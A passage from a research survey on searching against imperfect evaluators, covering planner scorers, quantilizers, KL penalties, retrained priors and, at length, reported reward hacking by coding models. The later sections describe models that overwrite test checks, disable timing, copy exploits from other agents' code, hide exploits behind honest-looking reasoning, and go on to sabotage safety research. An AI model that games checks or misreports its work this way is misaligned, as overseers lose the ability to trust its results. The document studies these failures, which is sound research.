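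In tests at 2,042 states where the true error spread could be computed, the rule never lost true return. Standard hard search gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but its loss at the worst state ranged from 1.6 to 8 standard deviations of true return. A planner that chooses again at every step has many chances to reach such a state.

The theorem covers only the choice among proposals at one state. The rule does not guarantee the return of a whole episode, because averaging plans, adding noise and looking only 20 steps ahead can also reduce it.

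### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

A held-out test uses pairs like those in the training data, and the two members of a pair often differ a great deal. The planner instead has to rank 256 small variations on one plan. The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels was right on 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return across the planner's proposals. The Hopper scorer did better on the proposals, where its correlation with the true reward was 0.66, than on the labeled data, where it was 0.08.

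Human labels made this worse because they left out the pairs that were hard to judge. The first author could not decide 55 of the 300 drawer pairs. When Bakshi and Bose labeled all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did as well when they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they instead dropped the 55 undecided pairs, it never opened the drawer, even though every remaining label was correct. Dropping the hard pairs raises measured accuracy but removes the comparisons that the planner most needs.

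Within each task, true return followed a curve in √KL like the one Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n. The curve's initial slope depended on the correlation across the proposals. No single KL budget would have suited all the tasks, because return peaked at about 1.4 nats on HalfCheetah and about 1 nat on Hopper, but fell from the start on the drawer and plate with 500 labels. On the drawer, search began to help at about 1,200 labels.

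At the same KL divergence, exponential and chi-squared weights did about equally well, so chi-squared weights helped mainly by staying closer to the prior. This is not strong evidence against the theory, because with 256 equally likely proposals, no density ratio can exceed 256, and the very rare actions on which the two penalties differ most never appear.

### The calibrated rule and its labeller

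To use the rule, a designer has to estimate the error spread on the planner's own proposals. Disagreement among five scorers underestimated it by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels share mistakes. Bakshi and Bose instead calibrate the scorer with new comparisons:

1. Someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's proposals.
2. The share c that the scorer orders the same way gives an estimated correlation, sin(π(c − ½)), which is exact for normally distributed values.
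3. At each step, the planner converts the correlation into an error spread and sets λ by the rule. If the correlation is zero or negative, it does not search.

A scorer that agrees on 60 of the 100 pairs has an estimated correlation of 0.31. The spread of its errors is then 95% of the spread of the scores, which allows very little search.

When pairs were ranked by true return, this was the safest method tested. It succeeded in all 50 runs on each arm task in the table, but it earned 86 to 94% of the cloned policy's return, so the cloned policy alone would have been better for those tasks. With the human-label scorer, the method did not search.

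A deployed robot has no access to true return, so a person must rank the pairs. The results for the human-label drawer scorer show that who ranks them matters a great deal.

| Source of the 100 rankings | Drawer opened | True return |
|---|---|---|
| True return | 50/50 | 852 |
| The author who labeled the training data | 5/10 | 574 |
| The same author, corrected for ties | 10/10 | 822 |
| The other author | 10/10 | 845 |

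If the labeller and the scorer make the same mistake, they agree, and the rule counts that agreement as evidence of accuracy. Independent mistakes lower the agreement, which only makes the planner more cautious. Ties also contributed to the loss here, because both authors called about 70% of these pairs ties and only the easy pairs remained. Correcting for the ties recovered most of the loss, but it would not reveal a bias that the labeller and the scorer share.

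### Where search helped

On the window task, search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392 at every label budget, even at the hardest search setting. Most of the states on this task lay outside the labeled data whether or not the planner searched, so leaving the data does not by itself make a scorer exploitable. Adding noise to the cloned plan lowered the return only slightly, and selection more than made up for the loss. The calibrated rule lost some of this gain because it was cautious. On HalfCheetah, gentle search beat the cloned policy, 480 to 412, although the runs varied widely.

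More labels helped on the drawer, where hard search with 2,000 synthetic labels earned 948, but not on the plate, where it earned 319. Choosing which movements to label mattered more than adding labels. With 500 labels for the drawer, Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on the first half, then used the other half to label movements that the planner produced with that scorer. Hard search then earned 834 instead of 504, though it still failed in 2 of 10 runs. When they also subtracted the disagreement among five scorers from the score, the planner opened the drawer every time and earned 975, compared with 898 for the cloned policy.

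## Long action sequences and priors that move

The limits discussed so far apply to a single choice. A working system makes thousands of choices, and its developers often retrain the prior on the results. The fourth premise is that the prior still protects against evaluator errors over many choices and after retraining.

### How mild limits multiply

Density ratios multiply along a sequence. Suppose a quantilizer samples from the better half of the prior's actions at each of 100 steps. It at most doubles the probability of any single action, but it can make a whole sequence 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as probable. A quantilizer that ranks complete plans and samples from the better half at most doubles the probability of any plan.

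For example, a trading program might buy or sell one unit at each of 100 steps. The people it imitates buy half the time and sell half the time, so their final positions average zero, with a standard deviation of 10. If the evaluator scores buying slightly higher than selling, the stepwise quantilizer buys every time and ends up holding 100 units, ten standard deviations from the average. The whole-plan quantilizer ends up holding about 8 units on average.

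But the whole-plan limit leaves little room for improvement. If buying really is better, sampling from the best 1% of plans still yields only about 27 units, and the gain per step shrinks further as plans get longer. This may be one reason ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, a result of Taylor's that MIRI reports. Ranking whole plans also reduces the training data. Carey ranked complete episodes, so the strictest quantilizer could learn from only about 38 of the 3,835 hopping demonstrations.

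KL divergence adds up across the tokens of a sequence. A language model that diverges from its prior by an average of 0.01 nats per token has diverged by 100 nats by the end of a 10,000-token answer. That is enough for the model to always produce a text that the prior would produce about once in 10⁴³ attempts. The per-token average also doesn't show where the divergence occurs, and most of it could be in the first few sentences.

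Accumulation does not always matter. If each step does separate harm and no step affects the others, the stepwise quantilizer at most doubles the expected total harm. Accumulation is dangerous when the harm depends on where the sequence leads, as it does with the trader's position.

### Limiting the states a system reaches

Quantilal control extends quantilizers to sequences by limiting how often the system visits each state. Let v_p(s) be the share of time that the searched policy spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let v_q(s) be the same share under the prior. Each state carries a hidden penalty that is never negative and averages at most η under the prior. The policy then maximizes the return it can guarantee,

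average reward − η · max v_p(s)/v_q(s),

where the maximum runs over all states. As with ordinary quantilizers, the worst case puts the whole penalty where the search has raised the probability most, which here is the state whose visits have increased the most.

This limit would stop the trader, because people almost never hold 100 units. But it would let a system play 100 separate games and choose the better of two equally likely moves in each, since no state's visits would more than double. Quantilal control therefore permits steady improvement that whole-plan quantilization rules out. It assumes a finite environment with known transition probabilities, where linear programming finds the guaranteed value efficiently. It also assumes that harm depends on individual states, so if the description of a state leaves out the trader's position, the limit cannot protect against a dangerous position.

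*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) applies a similar idea to environments that are too large to list. In one example, a controller gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and its score puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has nearly the same action probabilities as the prior, but the patients' glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

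A two-state version of their counterexample shows how this happens. An agent nearly always starts in a good state, and under the prior it has a 1% chance at each step of moving permanently to a bad state. With a discount factor of 0.99, it spends half its discounted time in each state. If a new policy raises the chance to 2%, the KL divergence in the good state is only about 0.004 nats per step, but the share of discounted time in the bad state rises to two thirds. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on the average divergence between action probabilities, using any of the standard divergences, can guarantee an improvement in every environment.

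The average fails here, but the total KL divergence over the run is about 0.13 nats and does not vanish as the horizon grows. The total is never smaller than the KL divergence between the two policies' state visits, so limiting it also limits where the system goes. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two are equal for plain text generation, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. In other settings, a limit on the total can be far too strict. In the 100 separate games, the total reaches 69 nats even though no state's visits more than double.

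### A penalty on visits

Suppose the score and the true reward have a correlation of r across the states and actions that the prior visits. If gains are in standard deviations under the prior, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (score gain − √(1 − r²) · √χ²) / r,

where χ² compares the two policies' visits. This is the earlier chi-squared bound applied to visits. With r = 0.6 and χ² = 1, the score must rise by more than 0.8 before the bound guarantees any true gain. At that distance the score cannot rise by more than 1, so the guarantee never exceeds a third of a standard deviation.

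The method, ORPO, subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the score. Nobody can calculate visits exactly in a large environment, so a second network learns to distinguish the new policy's visits from the prior's, and its output estimates the density ratio.

They tested ORPO in environments where unrestrained training was known to go wrong. In a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars shared the road with simulated human drivers. The score was average speed and the true goal was short commutes, so the cars learned to block the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely. The score in a pandemic simulator left out the political damage from lockdowns. In a small grid world, a tomato-watering robot earned credit for standing in a sprinkler because every tomato appeared watered from there. The table gives median true reward over five runs, in thousands for the traffic and glucose environments.

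| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

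In the glucose task, switching the penalty from actions to visits produced nearly all of the improvement, and the choice between KL and chi-squared made little difference. In the traffic task, every penalty worked. In the pandemic task, the best policy in the table recovered only a small part of what training on the true reward achieved. A penalty on actions prevented the collapse in all four tasks, but in two of them it also prevented any real gain.

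Each figure uses the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, which a designer could not know. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) raise this objection in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They also report that the implementation gave too few updates to the network that compares visits, so ORPO's policies still reached some states and actions that the prior rarely or never visits. Training that network longer greatly reduced these visits. In the pandemic and glucose tasks it flagged none, though it may have missed them.

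Their alternative prepares for the worst true reward that has correlation r with the score. With g for the score gain, it guarantees a true gain of

r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

This bound is positive exactly when the older one is, so it identifies the same policies as safe improvements but guarantees a larger improvement for them. In experiments, the method beat ORPO on worst-case return. However, that measure excludes runs that reached states and actions the prior never visits, where the worst case is unbounded.

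### Why a good imitator cannot rule out strange behavior

All these methods need a prior that gives very little probability to things people would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a careful imitator cannot provide such a prior in new situations.

Training an imitator makes KL(human‖imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(agent‖imitator) small, but neither limits KL(agent‖human). Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 200. KL(human‖imitator) can be as low as 0.005 nats. If an agent takes the action every time, KL(agent‖imitator) is only 5.3 nats per action, although KL(agent‖human) is infinite.

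The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which treats every computer program as a possible explanation of human behavior and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of about 2⁻ⁿ. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Take any program that predicts people well. A somewhat longer program makes identical predictions until some event E happens, and after that it predicts whatever earns the agent nearly the highest possible reward.
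2. If E has never happened, the data fit both programs equally well. With L extra bits, the longer program keeps at least 2⁻ᴸ of the shorter one's weight, however much data the imitator sees.
3. When E happens, the agent can switch to the high-reward behavior at a total cost of about L bits, or 0.69 · L nats. The cost does not grow with time, because after the switch the imitator increasingly expects that behavior.

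L is the total length of the descriptions of the event, the reward and a number that depends on the history, plus a constant. It does not depend on how safely the people behaved. More data makes unprecedented events harder to describe, but the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without bound. A limit of 0.01 nats per token would allow 100 nats over 10,000 tokens, enough for an L of about 144 bits.

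Cohen and colleagues looked for something similar in a real model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation with a student, and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote those replies and also served as the prior. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because the agent ignored the penalty once it found a high-reward strategy. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

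With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, and staying silent after that added little more. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. When conversations were longer, the same budget produced at least as large a share of empty replies, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch total KL instead of KL per token. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teacher above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons.

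A budget of 10 nats permits behavior that would occur in about one in 22,000 conversations sampled from the prior. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so they infer that Mixtral overestimates how common this behavior is. Their inference is a guess about the training data. Web text contains broken transcripts and long runs of blank lines, which Mixtral may be predicting correctly.

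### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists near the imitator, but not that training would find it. It also assumes a single long lifetime with one budget, so it doesn't apply to an agent that works in short episodes with a budget well below L for each. L can't be computed in general, so nobody can tell whether a particular budget is safe.

Limited computing power may be a more serious objection. A short program can search through all possible policies, but it would take far too long to run. A real network has a fixed amount of computation per token and cannot predict the moves of a planner much stronger than itself. The prior would therefore assign each clever move a low probability, and the agent would be penalized every time. Silence avoids this repeated penalty because any network can predict more silence. In the experiment, silence was simple in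 itself, not because it earned a high reward, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a step of their argument untested.

They reply to the general objection that their imitator is idealized by saying that it is just an extremely careful and open-minded reasoner, so its failure should cause concern as real systems become more careful and open-minded. This is reasonable, though it makes the result more a warning about future priors than a measurement of current ones. The theorem also assumes that near-maximal reward is dangerous, and whether it is depends on the reward and on what the agent can do.

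Their remedy is a different imitator, which keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of human behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one explanation gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 each. The imitator then takes the actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and asks a person for help with probability 0.2. If the true explanation is in the set, no action gets more probability than the person would give it, so any KL budget relative to the imitator also holds relative to the person.

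The requests for help become rare, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. A group of separately trained networks could replace the set, though Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend that where a catastrophe is possible. The robot experiments support this caution, because the five scorers shared mistakes and so disagreed too little.

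### Retraining the prior

A separate problem arises when the prior changes during training, as AlphaZero's does, because each search can stay close to the current prior even as that prior moves.

*BOND* (2024), a method that trains a language model to produce its own best-of-n answers directly, relies on a simple identity. Taking the best of two from a distribution that is already best-of-two gives the best of four from the original. After M rounds the result is best-of-2ᴹ. No round more than doubles any answer's probability or moves more than 0.19 nats from the one before. In the running example, where one action in 10,000 scores 10 but is worth −100, an unchanged evaluator gives these results:

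| Rounds of best-of-two | Equivalent single search | Probability of the misjudged action | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.01% | 0.49 |
| 1 | Best of 2 | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| 3 | Best of 8 | 0.08% | 0.81 |
| 5 | Best of 32 | 0.32% | 0.65 |
| 7 | Best of 128 | 1.3% | −0.29 |
| 10 | Best of 1,024 | 9.7% | −8.8 |
| 14 | Best of 16,384 | 81% | −80 |

The practical version of *BOND* compares the model with a moving average of its own recent weights. In tests, its reward kept climbing where training toward a fixed n leveled off, and its KL divergence from the original model grew steadily. The paper presents not having to choose a level of regularization in advance as an advantage. But a fixed n also gives the search a stopping point, and the reported rewards are the reward model's scores, which would also rise if the model were exploiting the reward model's errors.

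### What fresh outcomes correct

Unlike the fixed reward model in this loop, AlphaZero's evaluator learns from finished games, which lets it correct its errors. If the search overrates a move, the moving prior makes the program play that move more often, and training on the lost games corrects the evaluator.

In the running example, suppose someone correctly labels 1,000 actions from the starting prior and another 1,000 after each round. By the end of round five, those 6,000 labels have a 99.8% chance of including the misjudged action, and expected true value is still above the prior's. If all 6,000 labels came from the starting prior, the chance would be only 45%. Small steps are therefore safer than one large jump if new labels arrive between them, but otherwise they only delay the same result.

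In language-model training, the new labels usually come from people. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that reward models become unreliable at high scores because they were trained on the initial model's outputs, which mostly score low. Some developers therefore have people judge the updated model's answers, retrain the reward model and repeat, which is slow and expensive.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. The evaluators had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. The gap between the evaluator's score and the true score narrowed each round, though the gains shrank after the third. Training the evaluator on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones. In the first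 round, true scores turned negative beyond about 200 nats from the original model. By the fourth round, true scores stayed positive at those distances in runs that restarted from the original model.

They also varied where each round of training began. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. When each round continued from the previous policy and used that policy as its anchor, the divergence compounded, and the average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Moving the starting point only part of the way produced steady improvement but could not recover runs that had gone badly wrong. Moving the anchor is not always harmful, since reference resets helped in some of the summarization experiments described earlier. But in Wolf and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty was very weak, and the policy had often exploited the evaluator before it became the new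 anchor. A new evaluator can stop rewarding an exploit, but a policy that has lost most of its variety may no longer produce the better answers it would need to learn from.

Some overoptimization remained after four rounds under every design. Far from the original model, the evaluator's scores again diverged from the true scores, because each set of labels covers only what the latest policy produces. The judge in these experiments was also correct by definition, whereas human judges can make the same error as the evaluator and so miss it. Some outcomes become known only after the system has acted. In the running example, if people can assess the misjudged action only by carrying it out, getting the first correct label means a loss of 100.

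## When the imitated behaviour already includes the exploit

Every limit so far compares search with the prior, so none of them stops search from choosing an action that the prior already makes likely. If the people whose behaviour an imitation prior learned from had chosen the running example's misjudged action one time in ten, a cap of 10 on the density ratio would let search choose it every time, at a KL divergence of only 2.3 nats. The third premise excludes such cases by assuming that the prior's behaviour is acceptable. There are now enough measurements of language models that write code to check this premise.

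### How gaming a test becomes likely

Developers usually score a model's program by running automated tests. A program can pass without solving the task, for example by quitting with a success code before the tests finish or by replacing the function that checks the answer. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model trained on human text can learn about these mechanisms from writing about programming tools without being inclined to use them.

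*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied how the inclination develops. In its task, a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the file that states the puzzle and the file that checks the answer, so it can also pass by changing the target or making the check always succeed. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models by reinforcement learning, with the check's verdict as the main reward. Only two learned to exploit the check, and the other six got better at the puzzle.

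Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these were exploits, because o4-mini sometimes tampered with the check when it could not find an answer. The fine-tuned models almost never exploited the check at first, but several began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One model with 7 billion parameters reached an exploit rate of 96%, although it had not learned to exploit the check when trained without the fine-tuning. It nearly always replaced the checking function, a trick found in the o4-mini solutions. A model that learned to exploit the check through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number instead.

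Not every model picked up the habit. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

Keeping only the attempts that pass the test cannot remove exploits, because exploits also pass, and on hard tasks it raises their share. Suppose a model games the test in 1% of its attempts at every task. Exploits make up 2% of its passing answers on a task it properly solves half the time, and 91% on a task it properly solves one time in 1,000. A developer who trains the next prior on those passing answers trains it to game the test as the normal way to handle a hard task.

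A very low starting rate gives some protection, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that it samples. A run that samples a million answers will probably never produce an exploit with a probability of one in a billion, but it will produce one with a probability of one in 10,000 about 100 times. Both rates look like zero in an ordinary test, which is probably why models that all seemed honest at the start ended up behaving so differently.

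Removing known exploits from the training data may not be enough either. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that fine-tuning on some exploits made models more likely to use others that were not in the training data. This happened in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models whether or not they were prompted to hack, but in Qwen models only when they were.

### Rates before and after reinforcement learning

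In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured reward hacking by o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released that year. It found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on its HCAST software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 reward hacked in every run of one of those tasks. One likely reason is that the RE-Bench tasks let the model read the scoring code. In one case, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code instead disabled part of the timing, then found and returned the correct answer that the scorer had already computed.

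When asked afterwards whether this plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered no all ten times. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried them. METR also paid people to attempt its tasks, with higher pay for higher scores, and knows of only one case in which someone cheated in this way, though people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late. A prior that imitated those people would come much closer to satisfying the third premise than one that imitated o3.

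The problem has outlasted o3. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes later METR tests in which an Anthropic agent used a loophole despite instructions not to.

METR had no version of o3 from before reinforcement learning to compare it with. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four open models with versions of the same models that had been trained to reason. They used eight settings, such as a sales assistant that could meet its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In all four pairs, the reasoning-trained model exploited its task more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The rate roughly quadrupled on average in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others.

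Part of the rise comes from greater ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in a task to exploit it. The Olmo 3 pair had the smallest rise. Its first model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of two of the other trained models, so it probably started with some of their behaviours.

How likely an exploit is also depends on the task. Qwen3-4B was one of the models that stayed below 20% in Countdown-Code, even after fine-tuning on the o4-mini solutions. In *Steering RL Training*, the same model could pass programming problems by overwriting an evaluation function. It learned to do this within about 100 steps in every observed run, without any prompt or earlier training that pointed to the exploit, and then did it 79% of the time.

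Models that learn to exploit tests can also start to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to hack Anthropic's own coding environments went on to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users in unrelated tests. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and found that training on documents can shift the prior. After training on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking favorably, the model learned to hack faster and more reliably, in nearly every run after 10 to 15 steps. It also became more misaligned afterwards than a model trained without the documents, even though they presented hacking as compatible with good behavior.

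### What a KL penalty does to a likely exploit

METR and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested finished models, so they could not vary the KL penalty. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, varied it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which repeated the Anthropic study with four open models. The prompt described three exploits and asked the model not to use them. The researchers set the penalty weight β to 0, 0.005 or 0.02, and every model learned to hack in most of these settings.

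All three weights are below the common value of 0.04, and even that value barely limits where training can end up, so this doesn't show what a strong penalty would do.

With the penalty at 0.02, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model more often used the exploit while its written reasoning described an honest attempt. Golechha and colleagues suggest that the model had memorized the exploit, which might also explain why misalignment was lower in those runs. The penalty may also contribute because it adds up over tokens. An exploit can be one short line of code, whereas a page of reasoning about how to cheat departs from the prior at many tokens. Keeping the usual reasoning and changing only the code would then earn the reward with the smallest penalty. If so, the penalty makes the exploit harder for a human monitor to notice without making it rarer.

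A strong penalty creates a different problem by holding the model to the prior's own mixture of exploits and correct answers. *Wrong the Same Way* tested this with a tiny model that answers multiplication problems. The checker accepted the right answer to each problem and one wrong one. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted ones. When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training without a penalty cut that share to 2.5% and brought true accuracy to 98%. A penalty with β = 0.3 kept the model from unlearning the prior's mistakes, so the share stayed at 13% and accuracy reached only 82%.

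### Ordinary mistakes

Most of the examples so far are deliberate-looking tricks. A prior can also reproduce ordinary programming mistakes that a weak test happens to accept.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks. One was rewarded on the original tests, about three per task, and the other on about a hundred generated tests per task. Neither was trained with a KL penalty. Zhang registered the main comparisons before collecting the data.

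The original tests rewarded many programs that the larger suite rejected, and an audit found that about half of these were wrong. But the share of such programs did not grow over 400 training steps, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. On new tasks, the two versions finished within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Two other model families gave similar results, and in one the share fell during training.

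Training here passed on the prior's errors without adding to them, while in Countdown-Code it made a rare exploit the usual answer. *Wrong the Same Way* reports that more universal exploits lead to more exploitation, which may explain the difference. The errors in Zhang's tests are each specific to one task, whereas replacing a checking function works on every task. Nobody has tested this explanation on large language models, and the models in Zhang's study were small.

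An error that is common under the prior is at least easy to find. Unlike the misjudged action in the running example, an exploit with a probability of 1% would almost certainly appear among 1,000 samples from the prior. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. This count predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But the check needs a second, better evaluator, at least for the sample.

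Which errors a developer repairs first can matter more than how many they repair. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way*, the checker accepted two wrong answers on each problem, one that was the same for every problem and one that varied. Fixing the shared errors left true accuracy up to 38 points higher than fixing the same number of varying ones.

### Exploits that arrive in the prompt

A language model's prior depends on its context, so an exploit that is very unlikely after a clean prompt can become likely once the prompt contains an example of it.

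Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained a small open model until it often added a configuration file that makes failed tests count as passed. They then gave other models several of its passing submissions from different tasks as reference code. The table shows how often the other models' submissions contained a confirmed exploit.

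| Model | 3 reference submissions | 10 reference submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

How often the exploit was copied depended on its form. A second source model ended its programs early instead of using a configuration file, and when given ten of its submissions, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the exploit only 18.6% of the time. Hu and colleagues think the configuration file looks like reusable testing equipment, while an early exit looks unrelated to the task. If so, some of the copying may be closer to careless reuse than to an attempt to cheat.

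No limit on distance from the prior would detect an exploit copied from a file in the prompt. A KL penalty or a density-ratio cap compares the system with the prior on the same prompt, and the prior would copy the file too, so the ratio is close to one. A developer who measures the prior's exploit rate on prompts that contain no exploits will underestimate the rate in a system where agents read one another's code.

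### Situations nobody demonstrated

Imitation gives little guidance in situations that no demonstrator has faced. The result on ideal Bayesian imitators concerned events that have never happened, but a more ordinary case is a task with no honest solution. Jose and Stastny altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct programs fail. However rare exploits are under the prior, they are then the only answers that training can reinforce once it samples them. The runs that learned to hack reached hacking rates near 100%.

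Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried giving models an honest alternative to the exploit. In one of their settings, the model must complete several tasks, but the file that describes one of them is empty. When the prompt told models to skip any task they could not do, Grok 4 invented an answer 7% of the time, and every other model did so less than 3% of the time. The option worked less well on programming problems with a wrong test. Across the three impossible settings, it greatly reduced exploits by the OpenAI and xAI models, but for the rest it had no effect or slightly increased them. A prompt like this makes the honest action more likely under the prior, but during training that action would also need a reward, or training would still favor the exploit.

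### Loopholes in program search

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to search for programs. The model proposes changes to existing programs, a scoring program rates the results, and some of the best go into the next prompt. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and found that it sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring.

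The clearest case was the first problem tried, which was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to its total size. The scoring program estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which uses the function's values at a limited number of points and can be badly wrong if the function varies sharply between them. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that received an impossibly high score.

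Georgiev and colleagues say that searching over programs may favor simple, structured objects because they have short descriptions. That preference was not enough to prevent the exploit here. Each round starts from the best-scoring programs so far, so small steps can lead the search to a function that the language model would almost never propose in a single step, much as repeated rounds of best-of-two add up to very strong selection.

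They did not rerun the problem, but they say they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds on several related problems under this restriction. For such functions, the overlap changes linearly between shifts that are whole multiples of the step width, so a program can find its minimum exactly. The restriction excludes the irregular functions, which a prior would only make rarer, but it also excludes any good solution that step functions can't approximate.

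On other problems, they checked the score a second way. For a problem about overlapping triangles, they computed the area with a geometry library and again by sampling many points. For an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record, the search only had to bring the total overlap below about 10⁻²⁰. A mathematical argument then showed that an exact arrangement exists nearby. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later project with AlphaEvolve, lists designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics as part of the mathematician's job.

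### Do learned habits need a robust evaluator?

Alex Turner argues in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* that search works against its evaluator because of a design choice. In the design Turner criticizes, which he calls grader optimization, one part of the system proposes plans with the aim of getting a high grade from another part. This aim favors plans that the grader overrates. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so the grader would have to judge an enormous number of strange plans correctly. Turner doubts that anyone can build such a grader.

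In the alternative, the agent's learned values shape which plans it thinks of. Someone who wants a million dollars could plan to trick themselves into believing they have it, but they don't, because that would not get them the money. On this view, no evaluator has to be right about every input, since the agent never searches for inputs the evaluator misjudges. When a commenter asked how to keep the benefits of planning, Turner replied that agents can still plan, and that the mistake is to make the grader's output the goal.

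Critics answered that any useful agent must do something equivalent to optimizing against an evaluator inside itself, and that what the designer sees as an exploit may look to the agent like a clever idea. The usefulness objection to quantilizers also supports the critics, since a system that only imitates people will be about as capable as people. Greater capability has to come from search or training, and both select by a score. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR AI, argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model when the helper supplies its training signal, and that the risk also depends on how capable the system is.

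Some of the evidence favors Turner. METR's paid testers could have earned money by cheating, but almost none did. Six of Khalifa's eight models solved the puzzles even though they trained against a check they could have rewritten in one line. Neither evaluator was robust. AlphaEvolve closely matches the design Turner warns about, and whenever its scoring had a flaw of the right kind, it found the flaw.

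But o3's behaviour counts against the stronger claim that learned habits make a robust evaluator unnecessary. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores in these evaluations, and infers that it had learned to cheat from earlier training that rewarded cheating. A flawed evaluator used in training can produce a system that keeps cheating even when no evaluator rewards it. Turner's alternative therefore requires habits learned from a source that did not reward exploits, but much of the training of the most capable models is reinforcement learning against automatic scores.

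Search and training can make exploits reachable again, as the opposing view holds, and AlphaEvolve's new results and its false ones came from the same process. But not every gain in capability brings exploits with it. Zhang's models improved against weak tests without a growing share of wrong programs. GPT-5.5, one of the most capable models that Hu and colleagues tested, hardly ever copied the exploit, though this result comes from only one kind of test and doesn't show which part of GPT-5.5's training made the difference.
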